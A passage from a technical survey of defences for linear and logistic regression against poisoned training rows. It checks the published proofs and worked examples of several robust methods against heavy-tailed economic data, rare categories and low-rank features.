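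The second problem is the scale of the features. Feng and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, give them a variance of about 1/n. This is only a choice of units in linear regression, but it changes the model in logistic regression, where the label probabilities depend on the size of ⟨w, x⟩ and the length of w is fixed at 1. With 10,000 rows, a typical ⟨w, x⟩ would be 0.01 and the probability of a positive label about 50.25%, so the labels would be almost fair coin tosses. The proof avoids this by computing the agreement between labels and predictions as if the variance were 1, but the cutoff is still based on a variance of 1/n.

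If the variance is 1 throughout, the cutoff becomes $4\sqrt{\ln d+\ln n}$, which grows with the size of the table. With 10,000 clean rows, one normal feature and a true weight of 1, the cutoff is 12.1, and the products of the clean rows add up to about 4,130. The attacker adds 300 rows at x = 12 with negative labels, which all pass the cutoff and together subtract 3,600 from the total for the true weight. The trimming removes the 300 largest clean products, which subtracts about another 750. The total is now negative, so the method returns a weight of zero. The error is therefore 1 at γ = 0.03, although the published bound, with all its terms included, allows only about 0.5. The 3.54γ bound and the 36% breakdown share do not hold for the method as published.

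The third problem arises with many features. The cutoff comes from a bound on single values, but the algorithm applies it to the length of a whole row. With features of variance 1, a typical row has length √d, which exceeds the cutoff above about 195 features for 1,000 rows and about 235 for 10,000. With 275 features, as in the house data, and 10,000 normally distributed rows, the first step would delete about 95% of the clean rows. In the simulations, the features had variance 1 and the rows had a typical length of 4.5, so the printed cutoff of 0.40 would have deleted every row. The simulations must therefore have used a different cutoff.

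Raising the cutoff to allow for d features would keep the clean rows but also help the attacker. In a clean row of length 16, the length is spread over 275 features, and the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ is usually around 1. A poisoned row of the same length can point entirely in the direction of w, which makes the sum much larger, and a test of length alone cannot distinguish the two rows.

### Where to put the cutoff

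These problems arise even when the features are normally distributed. Heavy tails add another, because no single cutoff then keeps the clean rows and removes the attacker's.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 customers and one feature, such as income. If the feature is normally distributed, the largest value is usually about 4 standard deviations from the mean, and the standard bound $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ gives 4.3. If it instead has a Pareto distribution with tail index 2.5 and smallest value 1, the share of customers with values above $x$ is $x^{-2.5}$. About one customer in 10,000 then lies beyond 39.8, which is 26 standard deviations above the mean.

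Let the true slope be 1 and let the attacker add rows just inside the cutoff, with responses of the same size and the opposite sign. He cancels the slope when the squares of his values add up to as much as those of the remaining clean rows, measured from fixed averages. For the Pareto feature this gives:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Honest customers discarded | Poisoned rows that cancel the slope |
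|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 54 | 168 |
| 10 | 9 | 48 |
| 26 | 1 | 10 |

With a normal feature, a cutoff of 4.3 would discard almost no customers, and the attacker would need 541 rows. With the Pareto feature, the same cutoff discards 54 real customers and still makes the attack easier, because those customers supply more than half of the feature's variance. A cutoff of 26 keeps nearly all customers but lets the attacker erase the relation with ten rows (γ = 0.001).

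Taking logarithms helps. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal, and for the Pareto feature, the largest of 10,000 values falls from 26 to about 8 standard deviations above the mean. But it also changes the model, because with log income as the feature, doubling any income changes the prediction by the same amount. If the real relation is different, the model fits badly, even though the outliers are less extreme.

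### Tails in economic data

The tail index α describes how fast extreme values become rare. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) defines a Pareto tail as one where the share of values above x, multiplied by $x^\alpha$, approaches a positive constant as x grows. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is finite only if α is above 2, and the fourth moment (the average fourth power) is finite only if α is above 4.

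In surveys from eight countries, Hu estimates tail indices of 1.6 to 2.1 for household wealth and 2.7 to 4.7 for consumption. The Chinese surveys measure wealth without housing, and Hu treats only the estimates for Australia, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands as reliable enough to extrapolate beyond the observed range. Incomes seem to have similar tails. *Death, Taxes, and Inequality. Can a Minimal Model Explain Real Economic Inequality?* (2024) fits British and American incomes with a lognormal distribution for most people and a Pareto distribution for the richest.

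Insurance claims can have even heavier tails. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) estimates a tail index of about 1.4 to 1.5 for 2,167 Danish fire claims, which implies infinite variance. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that actuaries model most major damage losses with indices between 1 and 2. Motor claims have lighter tails, and according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), actuaries model them with a lognormal distribution, which is still heavy-tailed. If the logarithm of a lognormal variable has a standard deviation of 1, about one row in 10,000 lies more than 18 standard deviations above the mean.

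Corporate loans vary widely in size. *Granular Credit Risk* (Galaasen, Jamilov and colleagues, 2020) studied bank loans to Norwegian limited companies from 2003 to 2015 and estimated that the largest 20% of loans hold 80% of all credit. In a pure Pareto distribution, that share corresponds to a tail index of about 1.16. A consumer lender that caps its loans will not see such a tail in loan size, but it may see one in its customers' incomes.

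The evidence for power-law tails in property prices is mixed. MacKay (2010), in *London house prices are power-law distributed*, finds Pareto upper tails in the asking prices of six English cities. *Scaling behavior in land markets* estimates a tail index of about 1.7 for Japanese land prices. But Liu, Farahani and Serota (2023), in *Exploring Distributions of House Prices and House Price Indices*, analysed over 116,000 homes sold in and around Cincinnati and found that the power-law tail ends at a finite upper limit. Researchers often disagree about which distribution best describes a tail. *Beyond the Power Law* (2014), for example, finds that other distributions fit interbank data better than a power law does.

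A heavy-tailed response may come from unusual feature values rather than heavy-tailed noise. *House Price Distributions of Taiwan* (2010) finds a tail index of about 2.4 for house prices but a lognormal distribution for the price per unit of area. Some of the most expensive homes are very large, so in a regression on floor area, that part of the tail comes from the features.

### Heavy tails without an attacker

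OLS can go wrong on heavy-tailed data that nobody has touched. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, show that when the noise has a finite variance σ² but heavy tails, the error of OLS can reach about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\tau}}\quad\text{with probability } \tau,\qquad\text{against}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac dn}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{n}}$$

under sub-Gaussian assumptions. With 10,000 rows, 20 features and τ = 1%, these are 0.45σ and 0.07σ, leaving out constants. OLS may do well on most such tables and be badly wrong on one in a hundred.

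Other estimators remove most of this penalty. Minsker and colleagues proved that when the features are sub-Gaussian and the noise has at least four finite moments, their sparse regression method has the same error rate as it would with sub-Gaussian noise.

For heavy-tailed features, *Taming heavy-tailed features by shrinkage* (Zhu and Zhou, 2017) pulls extreme rows inwards instead of deleting them. If a row's size exceeds a threshold, the analyst scales all of its features down so that its size equals the threshold. He also clips extreme responses. The threshold grows in proportion to $(n/\ln n)^{1/4}$, which is 5.7 for 10,000 rows if the constant is 1. The largest customer in the example would then be scaled down from 26 to 5.7. Shrinking the data introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much more stable. If features and responses have finite fourth moments, the error is of order $\sqrt{d\ln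 n/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ for sub-Gaussian features.

Shrinkage would also weaken a poisoned row with a feature value of 26, cutting the square of that value by a factor of about 20. But Zhu and Zhou assume that the features are uncorrupted, so their theorem gives no guarantee against such a row.

Fire claims with an index of 1.5 need a different theory, because noise like that has no finite variance. Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, settle how well an analyst can do when the noise has a finite moment of some order α between 1 and 2. He starts from a median regression, computes the residuals, and sets the most extreme ones to zero. A standard robust method then estimates the remaining error in the weights, and he corrects them and repeats. He takes the limit for extreme residuals from a separate part of the data at each round,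 so he does not need to know α. Given enough rows and features with finite fourth moments, the error shrinks like

$$\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha},$$

and Tajdini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. At α = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many rows, whereas with a finite variance it takes four times as many. Their result also covers noise whose spread depends on the features, which is common in practice, since valuation errors tend to be larger for expensive houses. It does not include an attacker.

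### What an attacker gains from heavy tails

With an attacker, heavy tails do lasting damage. Suppose he controls a share ε of the rows and wants to shift an average without standing out. He can put his rows as far out as a share ε of the clean values might plausibly lie. For normal data with standard deviation σ, that is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the analyst knows only that the k-th moment is bounded, it can be about $\sigma\varepsilon^{-1/k}$. The shift is the share times the distance, so he can achieve

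$$\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\quad\text{for normal data,}\qquad \sigma\varepsilon^{\,1-1/k}\quad\text{with } k \text{ moments.}$$

More data does not reduce either shift, as long as the attacker keeps his share.

Minsker and colleagues proved that this limit is unavoidable when the attacker corrupts only responses. If the noise has k finite moments, no method can guarantee an error below a constant times $\sigma\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ in a model with an intercept. The earlier method that drives this error to zero relies on rows with large feature values, so it does not help with the intercept, whose column has the same value in every row. Their estimator comes within logarithmic factors of the limit. For heavy-tailed noise, though, the proof requires a failure probability that is tiny compared with the number of outliers, and the bound does not improve if the analyst accepts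 a larger one.

Other work concentrates on tuning such methods. Huber regression, for example, needs a threshold that separates small residuals from large ones, and the right value depends on the unknown spread of the noise. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Sasai and Fujisawa, 2025) alternates between estimating the weights and estimating the spread. To estimate the spread, it averages blocks of rows and takes the median of the averages, so that a few extreme rows cannot distort the result. The method tolerates corrupted responses and does not need their number as an input. *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination* (2024) also combines heavy-tailed noise with an attacker and cites training-data poisoning as the reason, but its attacker too can change only the responses.

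### Filtering the features first

Against an attacker who writes whole rows, Pensia and colleagues deal with leverage in a separate step before they fit the model:

1. Pair up the rows and replace each pair by its difference, divided by √2. This makes the distribution of the noise symmetric.
2. Find the direction, meaning the weighted sum of features, in which the rows vary most. If the variance there is too large, delete some rows at random, with a higher probability for those far out in that direction. Repeat until no direction has too much variance.
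3. Fit a Huber regression to the remaining rows.

The second step, covariate filtering, does not use the responses. It succeeds where Feng and colleagues' cutoff fails because it checks the variance along different directions instead of the lengths of the rows. In the attack on RoLR, the 300 rows at x = 12 raised the variance of the feature from 1 to about 5. In a table with 275 features, the same rows would raise the variance along their own direction just as much, even if their lengths were ordinary. Once filtering leaves no small group of rows with much leverage, Huber regression can limit the effect of any remaining large residuals.

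The first three lines below give the error rates that Pensia and colleagues proved under strong contamination of a share ε of the rows. The last two give the limits of Minsker and colleagues for corrupted responses. All of them leave out constants and sampling error.

| Clean data | Remaining error, in units of σ | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian features, known covariances | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
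| Features with four moments, known covariances | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Features with four moments, covariances known only roughly | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Noise with four moments, only responses corrupted | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Noise with two moments, only responses corrupted | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Moving from sub-Gaussian features to features with only four moments raises the error by about half at ε = 1%. Not knowing the covariances, the problem from the previous section, raises it much more.

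The filter also works with older methods in the third step. With least trimmed squares, the proved error bound is larger than with Huber regression, and Pensia and colleagues do not know whether the gap comes from the method or from their proof. Median regression has an error of about the average size of the noise, no matter how many rows there are, but it needs no tuning and provides a good starting point for the Huber fit.

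Pensia and colleagues simulated tables with 200 rows and 40 features, where the true weights had length 1. They first drew features and noise from Pareto distributions with index 2 and added no poison. Deleting 10 rows with the filter made both Huber regression and least trimmed squares clearly more accurate, while the error of OLS reached 37 in the worst of 50,000 runs. They then corrupted 20 rows, setting the response to 200 in all of them and every feature to 10, about 17 standard deviations out, in ten of them. OLS had errors between 18 and 150, and least trimmed squares without the filter had errors of up to 16. The filter, set to delete 30 rows, reduced the errors considerably. But ten identical rows so far out are easy to find, so the experiment does not show how well the method works against a stealthy attack.

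The theorems require finite fourth moments, which means a tail index above 4. Among the estimates above, only those for consumption in Germany and Finland are that high. The estimates for wealth, fire claims and corporate loans are far lower, so an analyst would have to transform or cap such features before the theorems apply. The simulations suggest that the filter can help even when the assumption fails, since they used a Pareto variable with index 2, which has infinite variance. The analyst also needs an upper limit on ε, and the noise must be independent of the features. Valuation errors for expensive houses don't meet this last condition.

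Unknown covariances remain a problem even when the tails are light. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies a fast algorithm for normally distributed features. The algorithm needs a number of rows roughly proportional to d, and its error is about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$, where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. The guarantee holds only while εκ is below a constant. For the three correlated features in the earlier example, κ is 199, so if that constant is 1, the algorithm tolerates a poisoned share of only 0.5%. Other known algorithms avoid this dependence on κ but need about d² rows. A lender with 20 features and 10,000 customers has enough rows for them, but a valuation company with 275 features and 1,460 sales does not.

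The filter deletes some honest rows even where the theorems apply. It ignores the responses, so it treats a genuine customer with an enormous income like an attacker's row with the same features. This does little harm if one line describes all customers, since the remaining rows still determine its slope. But if the richest borrowers default for different reasons from everyone else, the lender has deleted the only evidence of this, and the model will misprice their loans.

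## Low-rank features as a replacement for independence

The trimmed inner product fails when features overlap, and correcting for the overlap requires a covariance matrix that an attacker can corrupt. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) and the 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues that grew out of it instead assume that features overlap. If many columns repeat the same information, all clean rows lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are features. A defender who finds this space can reject rows outside it and has fewer weights to estimate inside it.

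### Regression on a few directions

A feature matrix has rank k if every row is a weighted sum of the same k basic rows. A table that lists floor area in square metres, floor area in square feet and the number of rooms has three columns but rank 2. Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used to find this structure in data that have it only approximately. It finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Principal component regression (PCR) describes each row by its position along the first k directions, fits OLS to those k numbers, and converts the result back into weights on the original features.

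In the earlier example with three correlated features, whose true weights were 1, 1 and 0, the variances along the three principal directions are 1.99, 1 and 0.01. With k = 2, PCR drops the last direction and returns the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. These weights would mislead anyone who wants to know which features matter, but they predict well, with an MSE of 0.01 on a response with a variance of 2. They are also more stable than the weights from inverting the whole covariance matrix. An error of 0.01 in the correlations could reverse the signs of both real effects under full inversion, but it changes the PCR weights by less than 1%.

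*Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) gives conditions under which PCR is reliable on normally distributed data, including tables with more features than rows. The variance along the k-th direction must be well above zero, and the ratio of the total variance to the variance along the first direction must grow more slowly than the number of rows. The response must also depend mainly on the directions PCR keeps, because PCR loses any effect along the others.

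Huang and colleagues also tested PCR against a single poisoned row. Suppose a table contains only the row (1, 0) with a response of 1, and an attacker adds (1, 0.01) with a response of 2. OLS fits both rows exactly with weights of 1 and 100, so it predicts 101 for a new case at (1, 1). PCR with k = 1 predicts about 1.5. They prove that when features outnumber rows, one row of limited size can make the error of OLS as large as the attacker likes. In their simulations, which used 64 clean rows and 32 dominant directions, such a row did great damage to OLS but little to PCR or ridge regression.

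That attack targets a weakness of OLS, and Huang and colleagues leave attacks designed for PCR as an open problem. If nothing limits the size of a row, such an attack is easy to construct. For example, if 1,400 clean rows have a variance of 1 along each of their k directions, adding one row 100 units out in a new direction creates a variance of about 7 along it. The new direction becomes the first principal component and pushes one of the real directions out of the top k. PCR therefore needs a way to find the right directions in a poisoned table.

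### The model and the two stages

Liu and colleagues assume that the training data arise in three steps:

1. There are n clean rows of d features, and this feature matrix has rank k. The response is an exact linear function of the features.
2. Measurement adds an error of limited size to every feature value and a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to every response.
3. The attacker, who knows the clean data and the training method, adds n₁ = γn rows with any features and responses he likes.

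The clean features can be correlated or heavy-tailed. The defender first searches for the k-dimensional subspace that contains the clean rows. The defender then expresses every row in terms of k directions that span this subspace and fits a regression to the n rows with the smallest squared residuals, leaving out the other n₁. This requires an upper limit on k and a lower limit on n. Liu and colleagues call the procedure trimmed principal component regression.

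An attacker can interfere with either the subspace search or the regression. Poisoned rows outside the true subspace may lead the search to the wrong subspace. The search does not remove poisoned rows that lie inside the true subspace, so these can carry false responses into the regression.

### When the subspace can be found

With no errors in the features, the search is simple to describe. The defender goes through all sets of n rows until he finds one with rank k, and takes the subspace that those rows span. Whether this is the right subspace depends on how many clean rows fit into a smaller one. Let MS be the largest number of clean rows that lie in a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. The search always succeeds if

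$$n_1+\text{MS}<n.$$

Any n rows include at most n₁ poisoned ones, so at least n − n₁ are clean. If n − n₁ is greater than MS, these clean rows span all k dimensions, so any n rows of rank k must lie in the true subspace. Liu and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, an attacker can build a table for which no method finds the true subspace with probability above one half.

Any k − 1 rows fit into k − 1 dimensions, so MS is at least k − 1, and γ must be below 1 − (k − 1)/n. For 1,400 rows of rank 20, this limit is 0.986. If the features are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the normal, MS is exactly k − 1, because no more than k − 1 rows share a smaller subspace. The method could then withstand nearly as many poisoned rows as clean ones.

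### Fourteen thatched houses

Rare categories greatly lower the limit. Suppose that 14 of 1,400 houses have a thatched roof. The other 1,386 have a zero in the column for thatch, so they lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer. If no other feature is rarer, 13 poisoned rows are harmless because 13 + 1,386 is less than 1,400, but 14 reach the threshold, at γ = 0.01.

Suppose the table also has a column for a fire insurance surcharge, which applies to every thatched house and no other. The thatch and surcharge columns are then identical, and this kind of overlap makes a table low rank. The attacker adds 14 rows for thatched houses without a surcharge. Among the 1,386 ordinary houses and the 14 real thatched ones, the two columns always match. Among the ordinary houses and the 14 false ones, no house has a surcharge. Each group has 1,400 rows and the same rank, and nothing in the table shows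 which group is real.

The attacker can also corrupt the price of thatch without changing the subspace. Suppose each real price is exactly the sum of its parts (σ = 0) and thatch adds $20,000. The attacker adds 14 false thatched houses, surcharge included, at prices that imply a premium of $120,000. The defender keeps 1,400 of the 1,414 rows. He can fit those rows perfectly with a premium of $20,000 if he drops the false houses, or with a premium of $120,000 if he drops the real thatched ones. Both fits have zero error, so even a search through every possible set of rows can't determine which premium is correct.

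This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who write that without response noise "the adversary can do nothing when γ < 1" and that the method returns the same estimate as regression on clean data. Here γ is 0.01 and the defender has found the right subspace, but the attacker can still choose a false premium of any size.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Liu and colleagues show that the fit is accurate on average for the clean rows the defender keeps, then use the law of large numbers to extend this to all houses. This would be valid if the kept rows were a random sample of the clean ones, but the attacker influences which clean rows the defender drops. In the example, the fit with the false premium is perfect for the 1,386 clean rows the defender keeps and $100,000 off for each of the 14 the defender drops.

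Response noise makes things worse for the defender, because real thatched houses then scatter around the true premium while the attacker can place his rows exactly on the false one. The false fit has the smaller error, so an exhaustive search picks it. OLS without trimming would put the premium at about $70,000, halfway between the true and false premiums, so its estimate would be off by half as much.

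The claim is nearly right for features with a continuous distribution, because any k clean rows then determine the weights. A false model can therefore fit at most k − 1 clean rows, so an attacker needs almost as many poisoned rows as there are clean ones. But in tables with one-hot columns, the rarest category sets the threshold. If any category in the house data of Jagielski and colleagues held only one of the 467 clean training rows, a single poisoned row was enough to reach the threshold.

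Even when it reaches the threshold, the attack on thatch changes the predicted prices of only about 1% of houses. It would therefore help a developer selling thatched houses much more than someone trying to ruin the whole model.

Allowing for many poisoned rows does not solve the problem either. If the defender drops 14 rows from an unpoisoned, noise-free table, those rows may include every thatched house, and any premium for thatch would then fit the remaining rows.

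### Errors in the features

Real measurements contain errors, so clean rows lie near a low-dimensional subspace, not exactly in it. Liu and colleagues extend their result to this case by comparing two distances. The noise residual is the distance of all n clean rows, errors included, from the true subspace. The sub-matrix residual is the smallest distance of any n − n₁ of those rows from any other k-dimensional subspace. If the sub-matrix residual is larger, searching for the n rows closest to some k-dimensional subspace finds the true subspace exactly. Otherwise, no method can do so reliably.

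However, the sub-matrix residual is never larger than the noise residual once the features contain errors and the attacker has at least one row. Tilting the true subspace by a billionth of a degree gives a different subspace that is practically the same distance from each row. The sub-matrix residual can leave out the n₁ noisiest rows, while the noise residual includes every row, so the tilted subspace makes the sub-matrix residual smaller. The guarantee therefore covers only features without errors.

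This is less damaging than it sounds, because a subspace that is a billionth of a degree off predicts as well as the true one. But Liu and colleagues do not prove a limit on how far off the defender's subspace can be, which a useful theorem would provide. Their simulations suggest that the method often gets close. With small random errors in the features, it recovered the clean matrix well when fewer than 120 rows were poisoned, while an older method failed in most cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method failed more often above 120 because the condition on the two distances might no longer hold, but the condition did not hold below 120 either.

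### The error bound

For responses with noise, the proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{prediction error})^2\big]\;\le\;4\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}\right)^{2}\log h$$

with probability at least $1-c/h^2$, where c is a constant and the defender can choose any h above 1. The prediction error here is the gap between the fitted and the true model's predictions. A higher h makes the bound more certain but also larger. Both versions of the paper print log c instead of log h in the statement of the result. Taken literally, the bound would then be certain at no cost, since h could grow without limit.

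The bound barely depends on the attacker. Without its logarithmic factor, it is 16σ² at γ = 0, 18.6σ² at γ = 0.25 and 23.3σ² at γ = 0.5. With no poisoned rows, the method drops nothing and is OLS on k directions, whose error is about σ²k/n. With 20 directions and 10,000 rows, that error is 0.002σ², so the bound is at least 8,000 times too high if the logarithm is at least 1. The bound also does not shrink as the defender collects more data.

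Suppose the defender wants to be 99% sure and c is 1. Then h is 10 and the bound at γ = 0 is about 37σ². Always predicting the average response has an error equal to the variance that the features explain. The bound therefore guarantees a result better than predicting the average only if the features explain more than 97% of the variance of the response, which few models of house prices or loan losses achieve.

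Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The proof replaces each squared response error with a high limit that a single error rarely exceeds, but the sum of many squared errors is close to nσ². Using that sum gives a bound of 4σ²/(1 − γ) for the clean rows that the defender keeps, with no logarithm. This bound is still 4σ² when there is no attacker. Ignoring constants, the error bounds that Pensia and colleagues proved for their filter at ε = 1% are far smaller, though they require finite fourth moments. Rearranging the sum also doesn't help the owners of thatched houses, because the bound covers only the rows that remain after trimming.

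### The algorithm that runs

A search through every set of rows is impossible in practice. There are more than 10³³ ways to drop 14 rows from 1,414. Liu and colleagues therefore use an alternating algorithm:

1. Pick n rows at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the error of every row in the table, and select the n rows with the smallest errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

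*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* uses the same idea to find the subspace, where a row's error is its distance from the current subspace. The paper proves that the total error of the selected rows converges, because neither refitting nor reselecting can increase it. But the algorithm can settle at a poor solution. The proofs about exact recovery and prediction error assume the best possible selection, so they do not cover this algorithm.

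In one example, 100 clean rows with x = 1 or x = −1 lie on a line with slope 1, and ten poisoned rows lie at (20, −20). An exhaustive search finds the true slope because dropping the ten poisoned rows gives a perfect fit. A random selection of 100 rows will contain about nine of the poisoned ones, which pull the slope to about −0.95. At that slope, the poisoned rows have residuals of about 1 and the clean rows have residuals of about 1.95. From nearly every random start, the algorithm then leaves out ten clean rows, keeps all ten poisoned ones, and stops at a slope of −0.956.

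Liu and colleagues observed that random starts usually led to near-optimal solutions in their experiments. This is evidence only about the attacks they tried, none of which was designed to trap the algorithm.

### Experiments on artificial data

To test the search for the subspace, Liu and colleagues generated tables of 400 rows and 400 features whose clean rows had rank 10. The poisoned rows also had rank 10 and shared five dimensions with the clean ones. The new method identified every poisoned row when up to 190 of the 400 rows were poisoned (γ = 0.90). Outlier pursuit, a 2010 method by Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi, began to fail at 20 poisoned rows.

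This result agrees well with the counting condition. For 400 rows and rank 10, the condition allows up to 195 poisoned rows, and the experiment increased the number of poisoned rows in steps of ten. The clean rows were combinations of normally distributed factors, so no direction was represented only by a small group of rows. The experiment therefore confirms the theory in its most favourable case but did not test rare categories.

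In the 2016 version of this test, the defender did not need to know the exact rank or the number of clean rows. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* reports perfect identification for any assumed rank from 10 to 20, provided the defender did not overestimate the number of clean rows. Success at ranks of 15 or more is puzzling because clean and poisoned rows together span only 15 dimensions. At those ranks, every row can fit perfectly, so the total error is the same whichever rows are dropped. The alternating algorithm may have succeeded there for reasons that the theory does not explain.

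Liu and colleagues tested the regression stage in a separate experiment. They generated tables with 20 features of rank 20, so there was no smaller subspace to find, and poisoned between 10 and 200 of 400 rows. Trimmed regression predicted nearly as well as OLS fitted to the clean rows alone. Errors were orders of magnitude larger for the trimmed inner product of Chen and colleagues, which had beaten undefended OLS on the tables of the 2016 version. Liu and colleagues left it out of their graph.

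The comparison was unfair to Chen and colleagues' method, the trimmed inner product, which needs the features to have equal variance in every direction. Each feature was a random combination of the same 20 hidden factors. In tables made this way, the variance in the widest direction is typically several thousand times that in the narrowest. The method's failure therefore doesn't show that trimmed regression would outperform it on data that suit both.

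The choice of attack also favoured the defender. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that the attacker knows the defence, but in this experiment they used the older attack by Xiao and co-authors, which targets ordinary linear models.

### Malicious websites

The one test on real data used web traffic from a large company. Liu and colleagues described each website by 91 features, such as the number of connections, the length of its addresses and the age of its domain name. They labeled a site malicious if at least three antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and harmless if none did and it was among the 100,000 most popular sites on the web. They removed the remaining sites. They trained the model on three months of data and used it to predict a score between 0 and 1 for sites in a fourth month, with 0.5 as the cutoff between the two classes.

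Liu and colleagues used a dataset of 18,000 records in total. Ridge regression lost accuracy rapidly after about 4,000 of them (22%) were poisoned, while the new method stayed almost perfect until more than 10,000 (55%) were.

The percentages are the poisoned rows divided by 18,000, but it is unclear what the 18,000 include. If they are the clean training rows, then 55% is the poisoning ratio γ, and the poisoned share ε is 10,000/28,000, or 36%. If they also include the test month, there were fewer clean training rows, and both γ and ε are higher. If they include the poisoned rows, only 8,000 rows were clean and γ was 1.25. At that ratio the error bound does not exist, and a capable attacker could defeat any method. The first two readings fit the paper's model, in which the attacker adds rows to a clean table. On those readings the result is impressive, but about a third of the training data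 was false, or somewhat more, rather than over half.

Because Liu and colleagues removed the doubtful sites, the two groups were probably easy to tell apart. False rows are easier to recognise when the clean rows fit a model closely, as in the noise-free theory, but prices and losses scatter much more. Liu and colleagues do not report the rank they assumed for the 91 features or how well a subspace of that rank fitted them, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from low rank and how much from trimming.

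### Small changes to every row

Other researchers protect low-rank methods from an attacker who changes every row a little. This could happen if all the sensors in a factory came from one compromised supplier. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, let the attacker shift each feature value in each row by up to δ. These small shifts add up when there are many features. With 10,000 features, shifting every value by 0.1 moves a row by a distance of 10, even if the row itself has length 1.

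Awasthi and colleagues' defence looks for a subspace in which small shifts to the feature values hardly change a row's position. Each subspace has a number κ such that shifting every value by δ moves a row's position within the subspace by at most κδ. With d features, κ lies between 1 and √d. For rows of length 1, ordinary PCA is only safe while δ is well below 1/√d, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a good subspace while δ is well below 1/κ. With 10,000 features and a κ of 2.5, the value that δ must stay well below rises from 0.01 to 0.4. The clean data must lie close to a subspace with a small κ, which low rank alone does not guarantee.

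*Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies a related problem, where the defender looks for one direction that involves only a few features and still has high variance after the worst perturbation of a given total size. Neither approach handles false sales or staged loans, because an added row can be arbitrarily far from any clean one.

### Whether real tables have low rank

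A year later, Jagielski and colleagues, including three of the four people who developed the low-rank method, dropped the low-rank assumption. They list a low-rank feature space, independence and sub-Gaussian data among the assumptions of earlier work. One advantage they claim for TRIM, their trimming method, is that its guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution of the training data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues are more critical, writing that the assumptions behind this method and two later defences are "not usually satisfied in practical settings where attackers also consider attack detectability". This reason is not convincing for the low-rank assumption, because low rank is a property of the clean rows, which an attacker who adds rows cannot change, and the theory already allows for poisoned rows inside the true subspace. The more serious doubt is whether clean economic data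 are close to low rank.

Some data are clearly close to low-rank. Awasthi and colleagues examined a standard set of small photographs in which each colour channel has 1,024 values. A subspace of 200 dimensions captured more than 99% of the signal, because neighbouring points in a picture tend to look alike. Economic tables also come close to low rank when a few common causes drive many columns, as with interest rates on bonds of different maturities.

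Ordinary correlations between features are not enough to make the data approximately low-rank. Suppose ten measures of a house's size all have a correlation of 0.7 with one another. The first principal direction accounts for 73% of their variance, but the rest is spread evenly over the other nine. Capturing 90% of the variance takes seven of the ten directions, which hardly simplifies the table.

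Categorical features fit the low-rank assumption less well. If 25 equally common neighbourhoods are encoded as one-hot columns, the columns always add up to 1, which removes one dimension, but the variance is equal in the remaining 24. Capturing 90% of the variance therefore takes 22 directions. The house and warfarin tables consist mostly of one-hot columns, so they are unlikely to be close to low rank, although Jagielski and colleagues do not report the tables' principal components.

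Units matter too. If all features run from 0 to 1, a category that covers half of the houses has a variance of 0.25, while floor area with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01. PCR with a small k would keep the category and might lose most of the information about floor area, even though floor area may matter far more for the price. Rescaling the columns would help, but as with the trimmed inner product, an attacker can distort the scales.

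A defender could use this behaviour to stop the attack on thatched houses. The column for thatch has a variance of about 0.01, so a small enough k removes it. The attacker's 14 rows then have almost no effect on the model's price for thatch, but the 14 real sales have almost none either. The model therefore values every thatched house as if it had an ordinary roof, which is $20,000 too low in the example, whether or not anyone attacks.

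## Trimming large residuals, and poisoned rows that do not have them

The last stage of Liu and colleagues' method fits a regression and leaves out the worst-fitting rows. This stage does not need low-rank features, and Jagielski and colleagues turned it into a separate defence, TRIM. TRIM relies on the assumption that the attacker's rows fit worse than the clean ones, rather than on assumptions about the clean data. This assumption holds for attackers who only want to do damage, but it can fail for those who also want to stay hidden.

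### The algorithm

Suppose a table has n clean rows and γn poisoned ones, and the defender knows n. TRIM uses the alternating algorithm from the previous section. It fits the model to n random rows, keeps the n rows with the smallest squared residuals, refits, and repeats until the loss on the kept rows stops changing. A row that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. The model can be OLS, ridge regression, LASSO or elastic net. TRIM tries to solve

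$$\min_{w,\;|I|=n}\ \text{MSE}(D_I,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where I is the set of kept rows and $D_I$ holds their data. For OLS this is least trimmed squares. Jagielski and colleagues describe their main contribution as applying trimming to penalised regression under attack.

### The two theorems

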